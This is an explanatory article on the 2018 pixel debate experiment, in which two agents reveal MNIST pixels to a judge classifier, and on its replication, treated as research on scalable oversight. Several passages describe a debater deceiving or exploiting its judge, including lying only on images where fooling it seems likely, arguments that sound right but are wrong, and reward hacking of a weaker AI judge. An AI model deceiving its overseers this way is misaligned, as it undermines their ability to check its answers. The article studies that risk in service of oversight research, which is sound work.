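# The pixel debate experiment: two agents revealing parts of an image to a judge that cannot see it

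## What was the pixel experiment meant to test?

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei had two software agents argue about which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge, an image-recognition program, could not see the image. One agent defended the true digit and the other a false one, and they argued only by taking turns revealing single pixels. With six pixels revealed, the honest agent won on 88.9% of the test images. When the judge instead received six pixels picked at random, it named the right digit on only 59.4%.

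Researchers at the AI company OpenAI built the game as a small model of a harder situation, in which people have to supervise a machine whose work they cannot check themselves. The game's task was to identify a handwritten digit, which people can ordinarily do without a debate.

### Answers that people cannot check

Machine-learning systems learn what people want from signals that people provide, and Irving and colleagues sort tasks by the kind of signal a person can give. For the easiest tasks, such as labeling a photograph or steering a robot's gripper to a block, a person can demonstrate what to do. For other tasks, a person can't demonstrate but can easily recognize success. Few people could control a simulated robot's joints to make it do a backflip, but anyone can tell whether it did one. It is harder to give a useful signal when a person can neither do the task nor judge the result,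 because the behavior is too complicated to follow or the answer has a flaw too subtle to notice. OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), gives the examples of an agent working in computer security and an agent coordinating a large set of industrial robots.

This problem is now called scalable oversight, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) defines as the supervision of AI systems more intelligent than humans. The danger can arise without malice. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) points out that a system that learns from human approval might have no standard of truth other than which answers people call best. Such training rewards wrong answers that sound right to people.

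One remedy is to have a second system point out flaws in the first system's answer. But the criticism may also contain a flaw that the person cannot detect, and so may any criticism of that criticism. Irving and colleagues proposed letting the systems continue this exchange as a debate.

### The debate game

In its simplest form the game has two agents, a human judge and five steps:

1. Both agents receive a question.
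2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each agent plays to maximize its own chance of winning.

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses, as in chess. If one agent wins with probability 0.7, the other wins with probability 0.3, so no agreement could make both better off. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents when both behave honestly, but noted that nobody has a definition of honesty to start from, so the agents could collude on false statements that sound consistent. Competition gives each agent a reason to expose the other's false statements. The debates are needed only in training. Afterwards, the process can stop at the second step, where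 an agent answers the question.

The paper's running example is the question of where to go on vacation. One agent proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali, which sounds warmer and better. The first agent replies that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who had not thought of the passport problem or its solution can still follow the exchange. The complete case for Bali would be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows a single path through it. If both agents are strong, each steers toward the path that suits it best, so the result on that one path is evidence about the rest of the tree.

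To see which questions a weak judge might settle with the help of such a game, "AI safety via debate" replaces the human with a fast computer program, H, that takes a question q and returns true or false. On its own, H can settle only what it can compute directly, H(q). If one agent may supply a supporting item x, H can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), "there is an x that H accepts". These are the problems known as NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. If an opponent may answer with y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), and the first agent wins only if it has an x that H accepts whatever the reply. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game can settle the problems in a class called PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

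Counting prime numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. Subtraction gives the count for the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, and Bob points to that half. Alice then has to split it the same way, and they repeat this until only one number is left, which the judge tests for primality. For a range of about a million, this takes 20 halvings, and the judge only has to add, subtract and check one number to catch the false total.

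The authors call these results only analogies. Their proof assumes that the agents have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no errors, and neither is true in practice. The proof also concerns which answers a judge could certify, not what agents can learn by playing. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be at the center of the theory.

In practice, the proposal depends on the paper's central claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." This is true by construction in the prime-counting game, since every false total has a false half for Bob to find. No theorem covers people arguing in words, and Irving and colleagues say that experiments have to settle the claim for each setting. If it holds, they hope that both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at the game's equilibria, where neither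 agent can do better by changing only its own strategy.

The claim could well be false. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) describes a debater who can easily produce long, complex and wrong arguments that a judge cannot tell from sound arguments of similar length and complexity. Experience with language models gives this worry some weight. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of models trained through debates before a weaker AI judge, treats exploitation of the judge as the default outcome unless extra measures restrict the debaters.

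### Seeing more in place of thinking better

A direct test of the central claim would have two agents that reason better than their judge debate a question the judge cannot answer. This was not feasible in 2018, because AI systems were mostly weaker than humans and handled ordinary language too poorly for the proposed debates. Nearly a year later, Irving and Askell still considered natural-language debate well beyond AI's abilities, and proposed that people act as the debaters in the meantime.

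Irving and colleagues got around both obstacles by replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". They gave the agents information that the judge lacked and limited how much of it the agents could reveal during the debate. Even a simple agent has an advantage if it can see an image that the judge cannot. In OpenAI's description, the full image represents information beyond human scale, and each uncovered pixel represents one point in a spoken argument.

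As in the original problem, the judge in the pixel experiment has to decide which player is right from a tiny, hand-picked part of what the players know. But the judge has no trouble taking in a pixel, whereas a person who hears one step of an expert's argument may still not understand it. Later experiments have moved toward this harder case. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for instance, the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer, and the hard part is telling whether the answer is correct.

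Irving regarded the toy setting as a stage to move beyond. He told Filan (2022), in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that he, Christiano and Amodei had reached a point where their safety ideas involved people and machines talking problems through, so they had to move to real language to find out how those ideas worked.

### Digits, pixels and scores

The images came from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits from 0 to 9 that researchers have long used to test new methods. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 squares, or pixels, for a total of 784. According to Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, each pixel is a whole number between 0 and 255 that gives its shade of gray. The background is black (0) and the pen strokes are light. A judge with six pixels has less than 1% of the image. The paper calls what the judge receives a sparse mask, meaning that a few pixels are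 revealed and the rest are hidden.

The judge was a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into fixed classes, here the ten digits. Classifiers that receive complete MNIST images get well over 99% of them right. This judge was therefore weak almost entirely because the experimenters withheld information from it, as the substitution required.

A classifier of this kind first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each of the ten digits. A standard formula called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If z₅ and z₆ are the logits for 5 and 6, the ratio of their probabilities is e^(z₅ − z₆), so a lead of 0.7 for the 5 gives it about twice the probability of the 6. Softmax preserves order, so the digit with the higher logit also has the higher probability. In the debate behind the 88.9% figure, the liar had to name its false digit before the first pixel was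 revealed, and the player whose digit had the higher logit at the end won.

The digit game fits fairly well with what Irving and Askell later wanted from a debate experiment. They wanted questions with known answers so that the results could be scored, and MNIST images come with labels. They wanted false answers to look plausible to the judge, and a handful of light pixels can fit several digits. They also wanted a complete proof to be too long for one debater to write out, and a player who can reveal only three pixels cannot draw a digit. The game falls short on realism, which they listed as desirable where possible.

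### Evidence that a player cannot fake

The pixel game is an extreme case of an extension that Irving and colleagues made to the basic debate. Some questions are too big to show to a person, such as whether a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky supports a theory of cosmic inflation, or which article about cats is the best on the internet. In the extended debate, the agents can reveal small parts of the question as they argue, such as a region of the photograph or a passage from a webpage.

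When the debaters can see something the judge cannot, debate works only if what they reveal cannot be a lie. The paper illustrates this condition with a coin flip. Two agents see how a coin landed, but the judge never does. The honest agent says heads and the liar says tails. The liar can copy anything the honest agent adds, such as that the light was good or that it looked twice. If the coin had landed tails, the two agents could have swapped arguments, and the judge would have heard the same debate. The judge can therefore only guess, however clever the debaters are and however long they talk.

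A pixel breaks this symmetry because an agent chooses which pixel to reveal but cannot change the value the judge sees. A lying agent that wants a 5 to pass for a 6 can reveal pixels that the two digits share and leave hidden the stroke that identifies the 5, but it cannot add a stroke that is absent. Evidence that an agent can show or withhold but cannot fake is called verifiable evidence. It was the only kind in the experiment, since the agents made no statements apart from the digits they claimed.

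Debates in language also need to rest on facts that a person can check. Irving told Filan that a debate is a tree of arguments whose leaves are such facts. He said that the set of facts everybody already knows is small, and one purpose of his later work on language models that support their claims with quotations was to enlarge it. The pixel experiment provided checkable facts from the start, so its result bears on the central claim only where such facts exist.

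### Why one player had to lie

"AI Safety via Debate" proposes a debate in which both agents choose their answers freely and may defend the same one, so neither has to lie. The paper describes the absence of an adversary whose job is to fool the judge as an advantage of this design. The experiment instead assigned the true digit to one agent, the honest player, and rewarded the other, the liar, when a false digit won.

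The experimenters made one agent lie so they could test whether honesty or lying was the better strategy. If both agents had been free to choose and had both named the correct digit, the judge would have had nothing to decide, and the experimenters would have learned little about how well lying works. Irving and colleagues reason that if the honest player wins against any liar, honesty is the optimal strategy, and training that reaches optimal play would produce an honest agent.

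Suppose an agent may pick any digit and its opponent tells the truth. If the agent also tells the truth, the two are evenly matched, and each can expect half a win per game. If it lies, it wins only the games that the assigned liar won, which were 11.1% of the total by OpenAI's count. An agent that had to choose one policy for all images would therefore do far better by being honest.

However, an agent that looks at each image first could tell the truth on most images and lie on the ones where it expects to fool the judge. The average is less informative about such an agent than it seems, because the argument for honesty applies to each image separately and fails on roughly one in nine.

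The inference also requires a capable liar. Irving and Askell warn that an experiment with debaters picked at random might show honesty winning even though practiced debaters would learn to lie successfully. In the 2018 experiment, a search program with full access to the judge chose the moves for both sides, so the liar could test its deceptions on the judge before committing to a pixel.

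## How was the game played?

Irving and colleagues first trained a classifier to identify a digit from a few of its pixels. They then used this classifier, unchanged, as the judge in debates between two players. They trained separate judges for four-pixel and six-pixel games.

### A judge that learned from random pixels

The judge was a convolutional neural network, a common type of image classifier that slides small filters across a picture. Each filter is a grid of adjustable numbers that responds to a local pattern, such as an edge or the end of a stroke. The experimenters took the design from a tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, and changed only the input.

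The tutorial's code, TensorFlow's *cnn_mnist.py* (2016), passes 32 filters of 5 by 5 pixels over the image. A pooling step then keeps the largest value in each 2-by-2 block, shrinking the grid from 28 by 28 to 14 by 14. Then 64 more filters and a second pooling step reduce the grid to 7 by 7. A layer of 1,024 units combines everything in that grid, and the last layer turns the result into the ten logits. With the judge's input, the network has about 3.3 million adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards.

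The tutorial's network takes in a single grid, the gray values of the whole image. The judge took in two grids of the same size, which the paper calls planes. One has a 1 wherever a player has revealed a pixel and a 0 everywhere else. The other has the gray values of the revealed pixels, again with 0 everywhere else. A network would normally need both, because a 0 among the gray values could mean either a black pixel or a hidden one. In this game the players could reveal only nonzero pixels, those that are not completely black, so a 0 always meant "hidden". The plane of ones and zeros mainly made a faint pixel at the edge of a stroke as conspicuous as a bright one. (The ban on black pixels probably also helped certain lies succeed.)

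In training, the network received a few random nonzero pixels of a digit together with the correct label. The Adam optimization method then adjusted the network's parameters so that it assigned that label a higher probability. Each adjustment used a batch of 128 images, and the learning rate, which scales the adjustments, was 0.0001. The six-pixel judge trained on 30,000 batches (3.84 million examples) and the four-pixel judge on 50,000 (6.4 million).

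MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so each one came up dozens of times, but according to OpenAI's announcement, the program drew new random pixels each time. *Sparse arrays of signatures for online character recognition* (2013) reports that a digit has about 150 nonzero pixels on average, which allows some 14 billion different sets of six. The judge would therefore almost never have seen the same six pixels from an image twice. Because it learned from random pixels, it had no experience of players who pick pixels to help or mislead.

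### Why the judge did not learn alongside the players

Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, had already used this order of training with two other neural networks, a teacher that picks examples and a student that guesses a concept from them. If both networks learn together, they can settle on any private code that works. The teacher could show a giraffe to mean "dog", and the student would get the answer right. Milli and colleagues therefore trained the student on random examples, stopped updating it, and then trained the teacher.

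In one of Milli and colleagues' tasks, the student had to guess a rectangle from two points. A teacher paired with a fixed student learned to give points near opposite corners, as human teachers tend to do. When the teacher and student learned together, they also solved the task, but the points had no clear relation to the rectangle. Training the student on random examples before the two networks learned together did not make the teacher's choices easier to interpret.

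Irving and colleagues cite this work for their procedure but give their own reason for not training the judge during the games. To correct the judge after a debate, someone would have to tell it which player was right. Debate is meant for questions where nobody has that information, so a judge that learned during the games would have relied on something unavailable in the intended use. Training the judge on labels beforehand weakens the test less, since a human judge also brings earlier knowledge to a debate. The drawback of a frozen judge is that it treats carefully selected pixels as if they were random, and later experimenters trained judges on chosen pixels instead.

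### One game of six pixels

OpenAI's announcement illustrates the game with an image of a 5. Alice, the liar, claims it is a 6, and Bob, the honest player, says it is a 5. Alice reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which a 5 and a 6 have in common. Bob responds with pixels at the top right, where most sixes have none. The table shows a complete game using these tactics, with invented positions and gray values.

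| Turn | Player | Row, column | Gray value | Part of the 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | 21, 13 | 253 | bottom of the curve |
| 2 | Bob | 6, 18 | 241 | right end of the top bar |
| 3 | Alice | 19, 17 | 254 | right side of the curve |
| 4 | Bob | 7, 16 | 198 | middle of the top bar |
| 5 | Alice | 20, 9 | 226 | left end of the curve |
| 6 | Bob | 5, 19 | 87 | faint upper edge of the top bar |

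After all six pixels have been revealed, the judge receives them with no record of who revealed them or in what order, and computes its ten logits. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 8 gets 2.6, the 5 gets 2.1, the 6 gets 1.4 and every other digit gets less than 1. Only the logits of the two claimed digits count, so Bob wins because his 5 has a higher logit than Alice's 6.

The size of his lead does not matter, and neither does the judge's own best guess, which would have been 8. In a four-pixel game, each player reveals two pixels instead of three, and the other rules are the same. Moving second is an advantage under these rules, so the experimenters ran the games in both orders.

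### A liar that can change its story

Bob won because Alice had to name her digit before the first pixel was revealed. Irving and colleagues call this rule precommitment, and they also tried the game without it. In that version the liar names no digit, all ten logits count, and the liar wins whenever the judge's top class is wrong. Alice would then win with the invented logits above, because the judge's top class is 8.

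The true digit has logit z_t and the lie has logit z_k. With precommitment, the honest player needs z_t > z_k at the end of the game. Without it, z_t must exceed all nine other logits. A strategy that achieves this would also beat each of the nine lies separately.

Bob may be able to beat a liar who commits to a digit in advance but lose to one who does not. Suppose he has three pixels that rule out a 6 and three different pixels that rule out an 8, but only three turns. A liar who has not committed can open with pixels that suit both digits, wait for Bob to use his turns against one of them, and then reveal pixels that suit the other. With precommitment, Bob knows from the start which digit he has to rule out.

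"AI safety via debate" treats precommitment as closer to the intended form of debate and includes the version without it as a harder case. In the paper's vacation example, an agent that has proposed Alaska and then hears the case for Bali cannot switch to Hawaii. It should lose, because the case for Bali was enough to defeat its original proposal. A short debate can settle a large question partly because the agents must keep to their initial positions.

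### How the players chose their pixels

Neither player had learned how to debate. The program that chose the pixels for both of them used Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores many possible continuations of a game and favors the moves that have worked out well. If a digit has 150 nonzero pixels, there are about 10 trillion ways to reveal six of them in order. For each move the program explored 10,000 continuations, or rollouts. A rollout went as follows:

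1. Starting from the current position, the program picks a pixel for the player whose turn it is, then one for the opponent, and continues until the mask is complete.
2. The judge computes its logits for that mask, which determine who would have won.
3. The program adds the result to its records for every position along the way and uses the updated records in the next rollout.

The difficulty is in the first step. A program that keeps returning to the best pixel so far may miss a better one, while a program that tries all pixels equally often wastes most of its effort on bad ones. Irving and colleagues give this formula for the choice:

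U(s, a) = c × P × √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

- s is a position in the game, meaning the set of pixels revealed so far.
- a is a pixel that the player could reveal next.
- N(s, a) is the number of times the search has already tried a from position s.
- Σ N(s, b) adds up these counts for every pixel b available at s.
- P is the prior, the weight a pixel has before the search has learned anything about it. In AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from which the formula comes, a trained network supplies this weight. The pixel experiment had no such network and gave every pixel the same weight, one divided by the number of nonzero pixels.
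- c is a constant that sets how strongly the search favors neglected moves. Here it was 1.

Suppose the search has passed through a position 2,500 times and the image has 150 nonzero pixels. The square root of 2,500 is 50, so a pixel the search has never tried gets 50/150, or about 0.33. A pixel it has tried 100 times gets about 0.003.

Taken alone, this formula would send every rollout to the pixel with the fewest visits, whether or not that pixel wins games. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) gives the complete rule for the family of programs that includes AlphaGo Zero. The search picks the move with the highest Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where Q(s, a) estimates how good the move is from the results so far. The pixel experiment presumably used the complete rule, since visit counts would otherwise be a poor guide to the best move.

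Let Q be the share of its rollouts that a pixel has won. Suppose pixel A has won 60 of 100, so its two terms add up to 0.60 + 0.003, or about 0.603. Pixel B has won one of two, so its total is 0.50 + 0.111, or 0.611. The next rollout goes to B despite its lower Q, because two rollouts are too few to judge it by. If B loses that rollout, its total drops to about 0.42 and A moves ahead again.

After 10,000 rollouts, the program reveals the pixel with the most visits and starts searching for the opponent's move. A pixel collects many visits only if choosing it keeps leading to wins, so luck is less likely to distort the visit count than an average over a few rollouts.

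Grill and colleagues note that searches of this kind play well with many rollouts relative to the number of available moves, and much worse with few. On the opening move, 10,000 rollouts allow about 67 for each of 150 pixels, and each pixel has billions of possible continuations, so the search's choice is more of an estimate. On the last move, about 145 pixels remain and each leads directly to a verdict, so the search can check them all and its choice should be close to perfect.

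### Nine games for every image

When the liar had to commit to a false digit, the experimenters played nine games for each image, one per false digit, and counted the image as a win for the liar if it won any of them. This was equivalent to the liar always committing to the lie that would work best, so they didn't have to build a way for it to choose.

This would be exactly right if the search played perfectly. But it breaks ties at random and explores only a small part of the tree, so the honest player sometimes loses a game it could have won. The liar needs to win only one of the nine games to take the image, so one such mistake by the honest player is enough to lose it, while a liar that makes a mistake still has eight other chances.

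Suppose the honest player could win all nine games on some image but goes wrong in 2% of them. The chance of at least one loss in nine games is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17%. An error rate of 2% per game would cost the honest player one image in six. (The 2% is invented.)

To reduce this effect, Irving and colleagues played each lie three times with different random seeds, the starting numbers that determine a program's random choices, and averaged the results. They do not explain how they combined the three results into a single verdict, and the strength of the correction depends on the method. If a lie had to win two of its three games to count, the 17% in the example would fall to about 1%. If an image could count as two-thirds of a win for the honest player, the loss would still be about 14%. In the experiment, averaging raised the honest win rate with six pixels from 87.7% to 88.9%.

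Playing nine lies with three seeds each makes 27 games per image. At six moves a game and 10,000 rollouts a move, that is about 1.6 million rollouts per image for each order of play, and MNIST's test set has 10,000 images. This brute-force approach was practical only because the judge was a small program that could give a verdict almost instantly.

### Players with full access to the judge

Players that learn from practice usually do somewhat worse on new cases than on the ones they practiced on, a loss called generalization error. The players in the pixel game had none because they learned nothing in advance. They ran a new search on every test image, and the judge that scored their rollouts also decided the game. "AI safety via debate" describes this as a model of the limit that trained debaters might approach. The judge did have generalization error, since the test images were new to it.

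An AI system debating before a person could not test thousands of endings on that person before making a statement, as the agents in this game could with their judge. It would have to predict the verdict from earlier debates. A liar would then be less sure that its deception would work, but an honest debater would also be less sure that its reply would counter the deception. The 2018 games cannot show which of them would be at a greater disadvantage, because both agents always had the same access to the judge.

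Full access also affects what "honest" means here. The honest player chose its pixels by the same search as the liar but with the opposite goal, revealing whatever raised the true digit's logit above the false one's. Such a pixel would often be a telling part of the stroke, like Bob's pixels at the top right of the 5, but it could also be one that happened to sway this particular network and that a person would not regard as evidence.

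## How much did debate raise accuracy in 2018?

Debate also helped when the players revealed only four pixels. With precommitment, the honest player then won on 85.2% of the test images, while the judge named the right digit from four random pixels on 48.2%. Irving and colleagues report the results separately for each order of play:

| Pixels | First to move | Judge accuracy, random pixels | Honest win rate, no precommitment | Honest win rate, precommitment |
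|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | honest player | 48.2% | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | liar | 48.2% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | mean of both | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | honest player | 59.4% | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | liar | 59.4% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | mean of both | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The precommitment column includes the averaging over three seeds. Averaging raised the four-pixel mean from 83.8%, about as small a change as the one from 87.7% with six pixels. (The table also has an 83.8%, for an honest player who moves first in the four-pixel game, but that is a different result that happens to have the same value.)

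With 10,000 test images, the standard error from the choice of images is at most half a percentage point, which is small compared with most of the differences in the table. But the results for each pixel count come from a single trained judge, and the paper does not show how much they would change with another one.

### What the baseline measures

The figures 59.4% and 88.9% measure different things. The 59.4% baseline is accuracy on a ten-way classification, where a blind guess would be right 10% of the time. The 88.9% is the share of images on which the honest player wins. In each game the judge compares only two digits, so a blind guess would be right half the time. Debate might have done better partly because the judge had an easier question.

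The honest player had to win nine games to win an image, so the judge's choosing between two digits instead of ten does not explain the higher accuracy. If the judge compares the true digit with each of the nine others using one fixed set of pixels, the true digit wins all nine comparisons exactly when its logit is the highest of the ten, which is also when the judge would classify the image correctly. With the same six random pixels in all nine games, the honest win rate would therefore have been 59.4%.

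Drawing new random pixels for each game would normally make the honest player's task harder, because one unlucky draw would be enough to lose the image. If the judge's logits were pure noise, for example, the true digit would win all nine comparisons one time in ten when every game used the same pixels, but only one time in 512 when each game used new ones. The improvement over the baseline must therefore come from the choice of pixels.

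The results without precommitment give the most direct comparison. The honest player then wins only if the judge's top class is the true digit, so its win rate equals the judge's accuracy on the pixels the players chose. With six pixels, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 74.4%, even though the liar chose half of them. Precommitment, which makes the liar name its digit in advance, added another 14.5 points. With four pixels, the players' choices added 11.5 points and precommitment added 25.5, so most of the improvement in the four-pixel game came from precommitment.

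The 88.9% figure is the honest player's win rate on the test set, as Irving and colleagues explain in OpenAI's announcement. The paper's abstract is less exact and says the experiment boosted the classifier's accuracy to 88.9%. This win rate differs from ordinary accuracy because, with precommitment, the honest player can win even when the judge gives the highest logit to a digit neither player claimed.

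One could turn the win rate into an accuracy by holding a debate between every pair of digits, 45 in all, and accepting the digit that wins all nine of its debates. The experimenters did not run this procedure. If the true digit wins all nine, every other digit has lost to it, so the procedure gives the right answer; otherwise it fails. Ignoring who moves first, its accuracy would equal the honest win rate, and nobody would have to know the true digit in advance.

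The random-pixel baseline is less useful for deciding whether lying helps a player win. The liar's win rate should instead be compared with 50%, the rate it would get by telling the truth against an honest opponent. Irving and colleagues argue that honesty has an advantage because the honest player always wins more often than the judge is right with random pixels. But in the four-pixel game without precommitment, a liar who moved second won on 49.0% of images, almost as often as if it had told the truth. In every other condition, the liar won on less than a third of images. With precommitment and six pixels, most of its wins came from claiming that the digit was an 8 or a 9.

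### Why naming the lie in advance helps

Precommitment lets the honest player use a different strategy (a plan that can react to the liar's pixels) against each false digit, instead of a single strategy that has to work against all nine. A perfect honest player can therefore never do worse with precommitment, and a very small game shows how it can do better.

Suppose the only labels are 5, 6 and 8, and the image is a 5. It has four nonzero pixels, and each player reveals one. Each pixel changes the 5's lead over the other two labels by a fixed amount, and the judge adds the amounts up. (The real judge was a neural network and did not simply add.)

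| Pixel | Change in the 5's lead over the 6 | Change in the 5's lead over the 8 |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | +3 |
| C | −2 | +1 |
| D | +1 | −2 |

Suppose the honest player moves first. If the liar has committed to the 6, the honest player reveals A. The liar's best reply is C, which leaves the 5 ahead of the 6 by 3 − 2 = 1. If the liar has committed to the 8, the honest player reveals B. The liar's best reply is then D, which leaves the 5 ahead of the 8 by 1. The honest player wins both games, but it needs to reveal a different pixel in each.

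Without precommitment, the liar wins whatever the honest player does. If the honest player opens with A, the liar reveals D, and the 5 leads the 6 by 4 but trails the 8 by 2. If the honest player opens with B, the liar reveals C, and the 6 wins by 2. The liar can answer C with B, or D with A, to produce the same two masks.

A judge shown a random pair of pixels would do better than that. Three of the six possible pairs (A and B, A and C, B and D) give the 5 the highest logit, so the judge would be right half the time. The rules of debate alone therefore do not guarantee higher accuracy than random pixels. The honest player beat the baseline even without precommitment, but this was found only with handwritten digits and this judge.

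If the tree search played close to perfectly, the gap between the two columns of win rates estimates how often real images behaved like the small game. With six pixels, there were about one in seven images on which the honest player could beat each lie separately but not all of them together. With four pixels it was about one in four, which makes sense, because the honest player then has only two pixels to answer every possible lie. Search errors are unlikely to explain the gap, because playing nine games per image made them hurt the honest player more with precommitment.

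### The advantage of moving second

In all four comparisons, the honest player did better when it moved second. With precommitment, the difference was about 3 points for both pixel counts. Without precommitment, it was 14.1 points with six pixels and 17.4 with four.

The small game shows why the order can matter more when the liar has not committed. If the liar instead moves first and reveals C, which favors the 6, the honest player replies with A, and the 5 leads both rivals by 1. If the liar reveals D, the honest player replies with B, with the same result. If the liar reveals A or B, the honest player reveals the other one. So whoever moves second wins this game unless the liar has precommitted, in which case the honest player wins in either order.

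For the general case, the paper argues in one sentence that if the first player has a winning strategy, the second player can steal it by ignoring the previous move on each turn. Mathematicians have used such strategy-stealing arguments for games like tic-tac-toe and Hex, where both players want the same kind of position. In the debate game, the players want opposite verdicts on the same mask, so the honest player would gain nothing by copying the liar. The argument works if it means that a player who can force a win when moving first can also force one when moving second.

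If the honest player has a strategy that wins when it moves first, it can also win when the liar moves first. The honest player ignores the liar's first pixel and reveals the one it would have opened with. After the liar's second pixel, it makes its planned reply to the liar's first, and it stays one pixel behind until the end. The final mask could therefore have come from a game in which the honest player moved first and followed its strategy, and the honest player wins all such games.

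This argument has a gap that the paper does not discuss. The liar may reveal the pixel that the honest player was about to reveal. In tic-tac-toe, a player who has already marked its planned square can mark any other square instead, because an extra mark never hurts. But an extra pixel can hurt in the pixel game, as C does when the liar claims a 6.

If the liar has already revealed the pixel the honest player wanted, the honest player can reveal any other pixel, x, and continue as if it had revealed the wanted pixel and the liar had replied with x. This works because the mask is the same either way, and a winning strategy has to work against every reply, including x. In the small game, a liar committed to the 6 might open with A so that the honest player can't. The 5 still stays ahead of the 6 whichever pixel comes next, by 3 after B, by 1 after C and by 4 after D.

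This exchange of pixels works because the judge does not know which player revealed each pixel. If the judge credited each player only with its own pixels, moving second could be a disadvantage, because the first player might win by taking the best pixel first.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, reach the same conclusion for a more general model inspired by the pixel game. In their "feature debates", two players take turns revealing features of a world to a judge who can take in only a limited number of them. They rely on the inequality

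max_x min_y φ(x, y) ≤ min_y max_x φ(x, y)

in which one player chooses x to make φ large and the other chooses y to make it small. On the left, the player who wants a large value has to choose first. On the right, that player chooses second, with the opponent's choice in view, and can do at least as well. Kovařík and Carey conclude that the second debater always has an edge, though the inequality allows the edge to be zero.

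The inequality assumes that neither player's choice removes an option from the other. Their rules violate this assumption because no feature may be revealed twice. The conclusion still holds for the same reason as in the pixel game, because their judge's belief depends only on which features have been revealed and their values.

None of this determines how large the advantage should be. Some of the measured difference probably came from the search, which was more reliable on the last move than on earlier ones. In a later repetition, most of the advantage disappeared as the search became stronger. A real debate also could not reserve the last move for the honest player, because nobody would know which player was honest. The means over both orders are therefore the fairest summary of the results.

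### No agent chose the pixels alone

In the 2018 debates, unlike in the random baseline, players who could see the image chose the pixels, and each player had an opponent. With six pixels and precommitment, these two changes together raised accuracy by 29.5 percentage points, but the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from having an opponent. To measure that, Irving and colleagues would have needed a third condition in which one agent named a digit and chose all six pixels itself.

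How a single agent with no opponent would have compared with debate is not obvious. In the small game, an agent arguing for a 5 would reveal A and B, and the 5 would lead both other digits by 3. An agent arguing for an 8 would reveal A and D, and the 8 would win by 2. The result would depend on the agent's goal, or on which digit is easiest to convince the judge of.

In a later version of the game, described in *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* (2026), the judge saw four of an image's 36 cells. Changing only which cells it saw raised its accuracy on MNIST from 60.59% with random cells to 99.24% with the cells that best supported the answer of a second classifier, which had seen the whole image.

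The same study adds a baseline without selection, which averages the judge's verdicts over every possible set of four cells. The 2018 baseline used only one random draw of pixels per image, while the search behind the debates ran the judge more than a million times. Simply running the judge on many random masks might therefore have produced some of the improvement. In the 2026 experiments, debate before a frozen judge did only slightly better than the average over all sets.

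## Did the result hold when others repeated it?

The main result held in a replication with a much smaller sample. In 2019, Vojtěch Kovařík, Anna Gajdova, David Lindner, Lukas Finnveden and Rajashree Agrawal rebuilt the digit game at the third AI Safety Camp, a program where small teams research AI safety. They reported that the honest player won about as often as Irving and colleagues had found. They also varied the strength of the players, tried the game on pictures of clothing, and used debates to train a new classifier.

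### A smaller sample and a different search

The team kept the rules of the 2018 game, including the versions with and without precommitment, and added a ten-pixel game to the four- and six-pixel ones. The honest player won more often when the players revealed more pixels. The team varied the search from 0 rollouts per move, where the players pick pixels at random, to 100,000, ten times as many as in 2018.

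The team also used standard Monte Carlo tree search instead of the AlphaGo Zero formula from the 2018 experiment. In its usual form, standard search adds c × √(ln N / n) to a move's average result, where N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c is a constant. After 2,500 visits to a position, a pixel with 100 tries gets a bonus of about 0.28 if c is 1, compared with about 0.003 under the 2018 formula. The standard rule therefore keeps returning to weak-looking pixels for much longer, so 10,000 rollouts may not produce equally strong players in the two programs.

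Strong search took a lot of computation, so the team ran it on few images. If the honest player wins a share p of n images, the standard error of the win rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). The table gives this error for a win rate of 85%.

| Rollouts per move | Images | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3.6 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 3.6 |

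With 100 images, a measured rate of 85% is compatible with a true rate of about 78% to 92%. That is precise enough to confirm that debate did far better than the 2018 judge's 59.4% on six random pixels, but not to confirm smaller differences, such as the one between the 2018 results for four and six pixels with precommitment (85.2% and 88.9%).

The measured win rate dropped when rollouts increased from 10,000 to 100,000, and the team suggested that the small samples might be the reason. The drop could also be real, because extra rollouts strengthen the liar as well as the honest player.

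### Why moving second helped weak players most

The player who moved second had a very large advantage when the search was weak, but this mostly disappeared as the search became stronger. The team conjectured that moving second helps mainly because tree search is easier when there are fewer moves to look ahead.

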